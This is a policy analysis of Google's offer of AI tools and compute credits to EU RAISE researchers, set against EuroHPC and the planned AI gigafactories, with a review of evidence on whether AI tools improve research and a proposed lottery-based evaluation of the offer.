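Suppose a group gets 3,000 node-hours on Leonardo, a EuroHPC machine in Bologna whose AI nodes each have four chips based on Nvidia's A100:

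3,000 node-hours × 4 chips = 12,000 chip-hours

At Google's flex-start price of $2.00 an hour for an A100, the same 12,000 hours would cost $24,000. An average $15,000 share of Google's credits would buy 7,500 hours. An award of 20,000 node-hours (80,000 A100 hours), for a larger AI project, would be worth $160,000, or almost 11 average shares. Google's full $3 million would buy about as much A100 time as 19 such awards.

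Europe's public supercomputers are the better source for long calculations that a group can plan in advance. Google's credits are more convenient for short or unpredictable work, because researchers don't have to write a scientific proposal for each new project. Supercomputers also run most jobs from a queue, and users may have to adapt their software to the machine. Some EuroHPC systems have AMD chips, for example, while many AI programs were written for Nvidia's.

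EuroHPC provides computing but not Google's models. A research group that accepts Google's terms can install AlphaFold 3 or AlphaGenome on a suitable public machine, but it cannot install AlphaEvolve or WeatherNext 3. A researcher who wins time on Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer, might still want Google's offer for those two tools.

### The gigafactory plan

The EU wants to build as many as seven AI gigafactories. The Commission first presented them as part of InvestAI, a programme meant to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories. The plan has since grown, and under the call for bids that opened on 30 July 2026, the EU aims to combine up to €10 billion of public money with at least €20 billion from private investors.

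Public authorities will promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than pay for construction directly, and the companies that build it can use the promise to raise money. The EU's share is capped at 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, and participating countries must at least match it, according to *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) by the digital policy think tank Open Future.

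Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* describes two groups of sites, or lots:

| | Lot 1 | Lot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| EU money per site, first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum number of chips, first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
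| Minimum number of chips, second phase | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Participating countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain |

Europe's most powerful AI factory has about 25,000 such chips, so the smallest gigafactory would start at about that size. Seven complete sites would have at least 600,000 chips.

Only about €1 billion of the €30 billion for seven AI gigafactories had been committed by July 2026, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). The EU is contributing €1 billion to the first phase (4 × €100 million + 3 × €200 million) from its current budget. The second phase needs another €4 billion from the 2028 to 2034 budget, which EU leaders haven't agreed on.

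RAISE depends on these sites for most of the computing it has promised. Damiani reports in *European Commission launches ‘RAISE’ to promote use of artificial intelligence in science* that €600 million from Horizon Europe will secure dedicated gigafactory time for researchers, roughly 220 times the value of Google's credits. It isn't clear whether the €600 million is part of the EU's €1 billion for the first phase or is additional.

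### Where the plan stood in early December 2026

On 22 October, after receiving no bids for the AI gigafactories, the Commission moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). Companies often submit large bids at the last moment, so the absence of bids three weeks before the original deadline doesn't prove a lack of interest. But it contrasts with September 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, called the private sector's response "overwhelming".

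Two more delays followed. On 5 November, EuroHPC moved the Lot 1 deadline to 4 February 2027 so that countries could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At the end of November, the Lot 2 deadline moved to 30 December to give bidders more time. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) says that the Commission still expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and that construction should begin the same year.

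Stanciuc reports that a dispute between member states over competitiveness spending in the EU's next budget has held up the whole plan, though the official reasons for these delays don't include the budget. Both explanations are plausible. A company deciding whether to invest billions will want to know if the EU can pay for the second phase, and a national government can't easily promise to match an amount that nobody has set.

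Before EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, António Costa, who chaired the meeting, said it would deal with competitiveness and "AI sovereignty", according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). The leaders called for more investment and closer cooperation, but Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports no decision on funding. Von der Leyen estimated that Europe needs at least €500 billion for its wider aim of technological independence and promised a financing proposal for the next meeting. Costa said the leaders would return to AI in February 2027.

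Two weeks later, the leaders failed to agree on the budget itself, which needs the approval of all 27 countries. The Irish Times' *EU leaders ‘light years away’ from landing deal* (2026) had suggested before the summit that a deal was unlikely, and Euronews' *What now for the EU budget after a chaotic, inconclusive summit?* (2026) confirmed the failure. AiSeek's *EU leaders leave €1.582 trillion budget unresolved after 12-hour summit* (2026), a news summary, describes a proposal about 10% smaller than the original plan and says the leaders will try again on 17–18 December. A smaller budget doesn't necessarily mean less money for gigafactories, but they will have to compete with defence and other priorities.

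The gigafactory winners have up to 18 months from signing a contract to start operating. If they signed in April 2027, RAISE researchers could wait until October 2028 for the sites to open, even without further delays. A researcher who received Google's credits in early 2027, with a year to spend them, would have none left after early 2028. Unless Google renews the offer, it can't supply researchers until the gigafactories open, though EuroHPC's existing machines can.

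### How independent the new computing would be

European politicians use "technological sovereignty" to mean the ability to use and develop important technology without depending on decisions made abroad. Before the November meeting in Dublin, officials prepared a note for the leaders on Europe's reliance on overseas suppliers for computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe’s AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026). Synergy Research Group estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had about 70% of European cloud market sales, and European companies about 15%.

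Gigafactories would partly reduce this dependence. They would be in the EU, with a share of computing time guaranteed to public authorities, so no American company could withdraw that time from a university. But they will almost certainly use American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help the winning bidders get hardware, which El Derecho links to the recent trade agreement between the EU and the United States. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission tightened its chip requirements in November in a way that favours Nvidia's most expensive products.

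American companies may also take part in the gigafactories as bidders and customers. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) lists the United States, Britain, Japan and India among the countries whose companies can join. Open Future found that the tender lets the largest cloud companies act as "anchor customers", which rent much of a site's capacity in its early years. Their services there may be exempt from the site's sovereignty conditions. Google could therefore become a major customer of a gigafactory, even though the EU is supporting it partly to reduce its dependence on such companies.

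According to Open Future, the companies with enough demand to make the sites profitable are often those whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. Without them, the sites might be half-empty and need more public money. The tender partly addresses this conflict by requiring bidders to show how they will find more European customers over time. A university that avoids Google's offer because it wants to be independent of American technology will still find Nvidia or AMD chips in most of Europe's public machines.

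However, a chip supplier has less control than a cloud provider. A researcher would lose access to AlphaEvolve the same day Google closed their account. If Nvidia stopped selling to Europe, the chips already in JUPITER would keep working, although spare parts and updates would become a problem.

### The case against relying on Google

No critic seems to have published an objection to this particular offer. The closest complaint in the coverage, in Folha de S.Paulo, was that access had been restricted to researchers in the United States, which is an argument for more such offers. The objections below come from the wider debate about technology companies, universities and governments.

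Meredith Whittaker, who left Google in 2019 and now leads the messaging service Signal, argued in *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) that academics who want to work at the frontier of AI come to depend on the few companies that have the necessary data and computing power. This dependence can influence which questions they study and how freely they criticise the companies.

A research group that accepts Google's offer might spend a year writing scoring functions for AlphaEvolve, moving its data to Google Cloud and teaching students to use both. When the credits run out, paying Google may be easier than starting again elsewhere. The group may also choose problems that suit the tools it has, such as those whose solutions can be scored automatically.

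How serious this is depends on the tool. A group can run downloaded tools on another supplier's machines, but it would be harder to replace WeatherNext 3 or AlphaEarth embeddings for a growing season. AlphaEvolve is in between, because it writes programs in ordinary code and a group could continue the search with OpenEvolve. The cost of moving data should also fall. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act bars cloud companies from charging customers to switch suppliers, although this doesn't cover every download a researcher might make.

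A foreign government could also restrict access. European leaders worry that others could "weaponise" Europe's dependence on foreign technology, according to ChinaTechNews' *EU offers 10 billion euros for seven AI gigafactories* (2026). In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost access to a Microsoft email account after the United States sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not stopped providing services to the court itself.

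A more relevant example for laboratories is an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It would have limited sales of advanced AI chips to 17 of the 27 EU countries, including Poland and Portugal, both of which are now taking part in the gigafactory tender. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, just before companies had to comply. The rule also covered the weights of the largest closed AI models, but scientific models like AlphaFold 3 were far too small for it to apply.

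These cases show that Washington can cut off individuals and is willing to consider limits on allied countries. There is no sign that it wants to stop, for example, a Polish biologist from predicting protein structures. The risk to any one project is low, but the damage could be large for an institute that had put all its data and methods on one American service. Keeping a copy of the data and code elsewhere would prevent the worst of the damage.

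Finally, critics of the industry worry that offers like Google's make officials more sympathetic to it when they write or enforce rules. The credits probably cost Google well under $3 million, and in return it got international headlines, a connection with an EU science programme and a place among the first RAISE pledgers.

The event where Google made its offer gives the worry some support. *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash* (Carolan, 2026) reports that company executives dominated the agenda of the International AI Summit on 14 October. An Irish minister introduced Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, the morning's keynote speaker. In another session, a former EU commissioner asked leaders from Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson what kind of regulation Europe should pursue. Protesters outside objected to the lack of independent and critical voices. The organisers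 had added one trade union representative in the weeks before the summit, after members of the Irish parliament complained to the minister in charge.

Carolan's report is good evidence that the industry had privileged access to officials in Dublin, but it doesn't mention Google's offer or link the access to gifts. The organisers probably invited the executives because their companies are economically important and because the Irish government wanted the country to look innovative, which several people at the summit thought was the event's main purpose.

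The $3 million is also unlikely to change how the EU treats Google. In September 2025, the Commission fined the company €2.95 billion, about a thousand times the value of the credits, over its advertising business. The officials who handle competition cases work in a different department from those who run RAISE. Goodwill is more likely to affect smaller decisions about the programme, such as whether the Commission asks hard questions about Google's pledge at the yearly review.

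### The case for accepting

Supporters of such offers can point to the quality of the tools. This argument is strongest for AlphaGenome and WeatherNext 3, which did well against their rivals in Google's own tests, and weaker for AlphaFold 3 and AlphaEvolve, because open systems have produced comparable results. Researchers could already use all five tools in some form, so their quality is a reason to accept the offer only if the offer provides better access or pays for more use.

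No report suggests that recipients must stop using other suppliers, though Google hasn't published the full terms. If they contain no such condition, a climate group could run WeatherNext on Google's machines, compare it with ECMWF's open model and do its largest simulations on a EuroHPC supercomputer. This would address most of the concern about dependence, but a small group may not have the time to maintain its software on several systems.

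The Commission's role in choosing the researchers makes it harder for Google to reward friendly academics, but it does not protect them if the company raises its prices or closes a service. The Commission could offer some protection by negotiating on behalf of all 200 researchers for a minimum period of access, notice before changes and help with moving data out. A single laboratory is unlikely to get these terms from Google.

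European companies are also part of the RAISE pledge scheme. The best known is Mistral, which makes general-purpose language models and has a partnership with CERN. The partnership is evidence that a leading European research institution can find an AI supplier in Europe. Mistral publishes the weights of some of its models, so a university can run them on its own computers or a public supercomputer and keep using them if the company changes its plans.

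Mistral can't replace most of what Google is offering. Its language models could help a researcher write code or could power an open system like OpenEvolve, but they don't forecast the weather or predict what a mutation does. The company also relies on Nvidia's chips for its computing. The concern about political influence applies to Mistral too, since its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, briefed the 27 leaders in person at their November meeting. A European company has at least as much reason as Google to want the EU's goodwill, because it hopes to win customers that a technological sovereignty policy would steer away from American suppliers.

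## Whether access to AI tools and compute improves research

The arguments for and against Google's offer both assume that access to its AI tools and compute makes a real difference to research. The tools may help scientists produce more or better work, the extra compute may remove a constraint on their work, and free access may reach people who would otherwise go without.

### Scientists who use AI publish more

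Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, searched 41.3 million natural science papers published since 1980 for those that used AI. They trained a language model to identify these from titles and abstracts, and checked a sample of its classifications against experts' judgements. It identified about 311,000 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

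AI probably caused only part of this difference. Well-funded laboratories with good programmers are more likely to adopt AI and would publish a lot anyway. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage, but they acknowledge they can't fully establish the cause.

The study may also inflate the gap because its analysis of careers counts anyone who has published an AI paper as an AI user. Suppose every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI, and AI had no effect on productivity. A scientist with 5 papers would have a 4% chance of counting as a user, and one with 50 papers would have a 31% chance. AI users would then look far more productive than other scientists.

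The study also covers mostly older techniques. The most common methods include support vector machines and principal component analysis, which scientists have used for decades, so the results are weak evidence about a tool like AlphaGenome.

Hao and colleagues also found that AI research covers a narrower range of subjects, a drawback for science as a whole. They converted each paper into a list of 768 numbers that represents its subject, then measured how widely a sample of papers was spread. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for other papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to engage with each other. The narrowing seems to happen mainly because AI research concentrates on subjects with plentiful data. AI could therefore help individual careers while drawing attention away from questions with little data.

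*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) reports more favourable results. Papers that used AI tended to be more novel and to receive more citations, in both the short and the long term. But the results depended on how researchers used AI. Work that adapted AI to a field's needs, as opposed to simply importing an outside tool, did well on citations and on studying new objects. This finding fits Google's offer of mostly finished tools less well than it fits RAISE's rule that doctoral candidates must help develop AI systems. Like the work of Hao and colleagues, the study measures associations, and its measures of creativity are indirect.

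### What AlphaFold 2 changed

AlphaFold 2, the predecessor of AlphaFold 3, is a better guide to what the offer might achieve. Google DeepMind built it, and scientists have had it as a finished tool since July 2021.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, analysed 5 million publications, patents and protein structures for the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group. They used citations to identify researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 and compared them with similar structural biologists who didn't.

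Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45–49% more experimental protein structures to the Protein Data Bank and tended to study less familiar proteins. The researchers' total number of papers rose by only 2.5%. Papers that built on AlphaFold 2 received about 29% more citations than ordinary structural biology papers, but papers that built on other leading methods had similar gains.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that a paper can cite AlphaFold 2 without using it, and that their matching can't account for everything that makes a laboratory adopt a new tool early. Their totals are also inconsistent. The summary gives 550,000 publications linked to AlphaFold 2, while the main text gives 41,000 linked directly and another 640,000 linked indirectly.

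The Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges that Google DeepMind helped pay for the study and says the lab kept full control of the method, analysis and report. Google DeepMind (2025) calls the work an "independent analysis" and highlights that research linked to AlphaFold 2 is twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. That result holds for individual papers, but the study found no significant increase for the researchers and laboratories that used the tool. The company also reports an increase of over 40% in "novel" structures, whereas the study's 45–49% increase is for all experimental structures.

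*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) avoids much of the selection problem by comparing proteins instead of scientists. When Google DeepMind released its predicted protein structures, about 8% of the proteins in a curated database already had an experimental structure. The predictions added little for those proteins but provided new information about the rest. Hill and Stein counted papers from 2017 to 2024 on 546,646 proteins and checked whether research on the two groups grew at different rates after the release.

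Research on previously unsolved proteins and research on solved ones had followed similar trends before 2021. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to the solved ones, and by 35–40% in the last year. Papers about the previously unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it unlikely that an unrelated event in 2021 caused the shift.

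This is strong evidence that AlphaFold changed what scientists study, but not that they did more research overall. Suppose the solved and unsolved proteins each had 100 papers a year before the release, and afterwards the unsolved proteins had 110 and the solved ones 90. Papers on unsolved proteins would have increased by 22% relative to papers on solved ones (110 ÷ 90 − 1), in the middle of Hill and Stein's range, but the total would still be 200.

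Hill and Stein also found that the number of experimental structures hardly changed after AlphaFold's release, despite the 45–49% rise among AlphaFold users. Productive laboratories may have adopted the tool first, a pattern found in research by Yu that Hill and Stein cite. Alternatively, users may have submitted more while other laboratories submitted less. In either case, the increase among users overstates AlphaFold's effect on the field.

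Researchers did change how they solved structures. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they often start from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut for just under half of the structures with no similar predecessor. The share then rose by 21 percentage points because an AlphaFold prediction could serve as the starting point.

*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) also found a shift towards unfamiliar proteins. The researchers tracked 245,396 experimental structures and report that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after AlphaFold 2. Both this result and the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found can be true, because AI attracts researchers to subjects with plenty of data, and AlphaFold supplied data on proteins that had none.

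The AlphaGenome Atlas could have a similar effect on little-studied parts of the genome, and AlphaEarth Foundations could do the same for regions with few field surveys. AlphaEvolve is more likely to narrow research, because it works only on problems whose solutions a computer can score.

AlphaFold's effect on medicine is less clear. Hill and Stein found no increase in early drug experiments on the previously unsolved proteins, although their estimate was imprecise. A company usually wants to know what a protein does and how it contributes to a disease before it looks for a drug, and a predicted structure doesn't provide that information.

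### A trial with 153 novices

None of these studies assigned AI to scientists at random. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, but with beginners and general language models. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks.

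Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few finishers, the trial could have missed a substantial benefit. Even if AI had doubled the number of finishers from 5 to 10, the difference would probably not have been statistically significant.

The partial results are more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis combining the tasks estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI, but the plausible range ran from a quarter less likely to more than 2.5 times as likely.

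The trial also showed why good answers don't always lead to good experiments. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials for one task, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Researchers with RAISE funding would notice many errors that a beginner misses, and the models of late 2026 are much better than those in the trial. The trial is therefore weak evidence about the 200 researchers, especially as the offer may not include Gemini.

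### When compute holds research back

For some problems, more compute clearly produces a better result. AlphaFold 3's predictions for antibodies kept improving up to 1,000 seeds, so a group that can afford only five is at a disadvantage. How much this speeds up the research depends on how much of the project consists of computing. If computing takes up a share s of the time and becomes k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by this factor:

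speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

A theoretical chemist who spends half of a project waiting for simulations would finish it 1.8 times as fast if the simulations ran ten times faster. With the same speedup, a biologist who spends 5% of a project on computing and the rest on experiments would finish only 1.05 times as fast, and might gain more from another technician. This calculation leaves out projects that are impossible without a large amount of compute, for which credits could matter much more.

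Laboratories usually need more than compute. In their review of earlier research, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson conclude that success with AI still depends on existing skills, resources and connections. For instance, laboratories where AI experts work with specialists in the field have an advantage, so compute credits would probably help them more than groups without such people.

The benefit of extra compute is hard to measure. Researchers can say what they lack, but they can less easily predict what they would achieve with it. Comparing universities with and without powerful computers doesn't isolate the effect of compute either, because rich and well-run universities are more likely to have such machines and would probably do better research anyway.

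The National AI Research Resource pilot, which the US National Science Foundation started in January 2024, is a public programme similar to Google's offer. It gives researchers computing, data and models from government agencies and companies, including Google. The number of projects such a programme accepts or turns away is good evidence of demand. To measure its effect on research, an evaluator would also have to find out what applicants who didn't get access did instead. The same applies to cloud companies' credit schemes, whose success stories don't account for projects that would have succeeded anyway.

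### Who free access reaches

The AlphaFold Database, which researchers can use without applying or winning a grant, is the best example of free access on a large scale. Google DeepMind created it with the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), whose bioinformatics institute near Cambridge hosts it. Gülen (2026), in *DeepMind’s AlphaFold Database hits 3 million researchers milestone*, reports Google's figures of more than 240 million predicted structures and over 3 million users in 190 countries, with more than a third of those users in low- and middle-income countries.

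Many of these users could not have obtained the same information otherwise. According to Hill and Stein, solving one protein structure by experiment takes months or years and may cost $100,000 or more. A small laboratory studying an obscure crop disease could not have paid that for every protein it wanted to study.

The number of users is a poor measure of scientific benefit. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson identified about 63,000 researchers whose papers directly cite AlphaFold 2 as part of their method, roughly 2% of the 3 million users Google counted. Their data are older than Google's count, and many users may be students or work for companies that don't publish. In their 2025 study of the database, *The Impact of Research Data Infrastructures*, Romasanta, Wareham and Pujol Priego write that the wider effects of such resources are poorly understood.

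Google's offer would reach at most 200 people, all of whom already have EU funding. The credits have to be limited because two people can't use the same chip-hour, but once Google has computed a prediction, letting another person download it costs very little. Google could reach far more researchers by publishing AlphaEarth embeddings for growing seasons, for instance, than by giving a few researchers access to the model.

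The offer also differs from the database in how scientists take part. As reported, Google chooses the tools and the researchers receive them. EMBL's *AI in Science Summit* quotes a speaker at RAISE's launch who said the programme aimed to copy the partnership between EMBL and Google DeepMind. The speaker attributed the partnership's success to well-curated data, an AI partner who understands science and "a dialogue between equals".

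Access may also do little for a laboratory that can't fit a tool into its work. The Innovation Growth Lab calls this integration the bottleneck for AI in science, and thinks AlphaFold 2 overcame it partly because it was free, accessible and accurate. Structural biologists could already use predicted structures in their work. A group that has never written a scoring function would need more help with AlphaEvolve.

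### Why the 200 can't be compared with other scientists

The 200 researchers will probably publish more than the average European scientist even if the tools have no effect, because experts will have selected their projects for excellence before Google gives them anything. If Google or the Commission reports such a difference in a few years, it won't by itself show that the tools helped.

Suppose the 200 researchers published an average of six papers each in the two years before they got access and seven in the two years after, while other scientists averaged three in both periods. Someone who compared only the later figures would attribute four extra papers per person to the offer. Comparing how much each group changed lowers the estimate to one. That extra paper could still be due to the RAISE grant, which pays for students and equipment. If RAISE researchers without Google's access also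 went from six papers to seven, the estimated effect of the offer would be zero.

Other RAISE researchers are therefore a better, though imperfect, comparison group. Those who want access are likely to have more computational projects than those who don't. The Commission may also choose the applicants it expects to do best.

### How to test the offer fairly

The Commission could solve this problem by drawing lots among applicants who have RAISE funding and a sensible use for the tools. The British Academy and the Volkswagen Foundation have already drawn lots among grant proposals that passed a quality check.

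With 400 eligible applicants, the lottery could create four groups of 100:

| | No credits | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| **No special model access** | Existing public routes only | Credits only |
| **Special model access** | Models only | Models and credits |

This design would separate the effect of the models from that of the compute. The group with neither could still use the free versions of Google's tools, so the test would measure what the offer adds to those free versions. The Commission should randomly assign whole laboratories instead of individuals, because colleagues share software and results. It should also balance the groups by field and career stage.

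If there were too few applicants to turn any away, the Commission could give them different amounts of credits instead. It could also give half of them access later, but that half would have to wait two or three years for a comparison of published results, and the tools might be out of date by then.

The evaluators should publish their measures and methods before the lottery. After two or three years, they would count the papers, datasets and software produced by everyone in each group, including researchers who never used their access. AI might help people publish faster without making their results more reliable, so independent laboratories could also try to replicate a random sample of findings from each group, without knowing which group each finding came from.

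Even a well-run test of this size could detect only large effects. For an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the smallest detectable effect is approximately:

difference = 2.8 × standard deviation × √(2 ÷ number of people per group)

Comparing researchers with credits to those without gives 200 people per group. If researchers publish six papers on average during the study, with a standard deviation of five, the smallest detectable difference is 1.4 papers, or 23%. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found an increase of 2.5%, which would be 0.15 papers here. Detecting that would take more than 17,000 people per group. Drawing lots by laboratory would make the test even less sensitive, though adjusting for each researcher's earlier output would help.

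The evaluators should therefore also measure what the tools affect more directly, such as how long a planned analysis takes, how many candidates a group can screen and how many of those succeed in the laboratory. These measures would give results sooner than publications.

The October news reports mention no study of whether the offer improves research, and The Brussels Times mentions only the yearly review of pledges. The Commission could add an evaluation to that review, but it would have to decide on a lottery before choosing the researchers. If it ranks the applicants instead, evaluators could still compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, though with 200 places that might leave only a few dozen people on each side.
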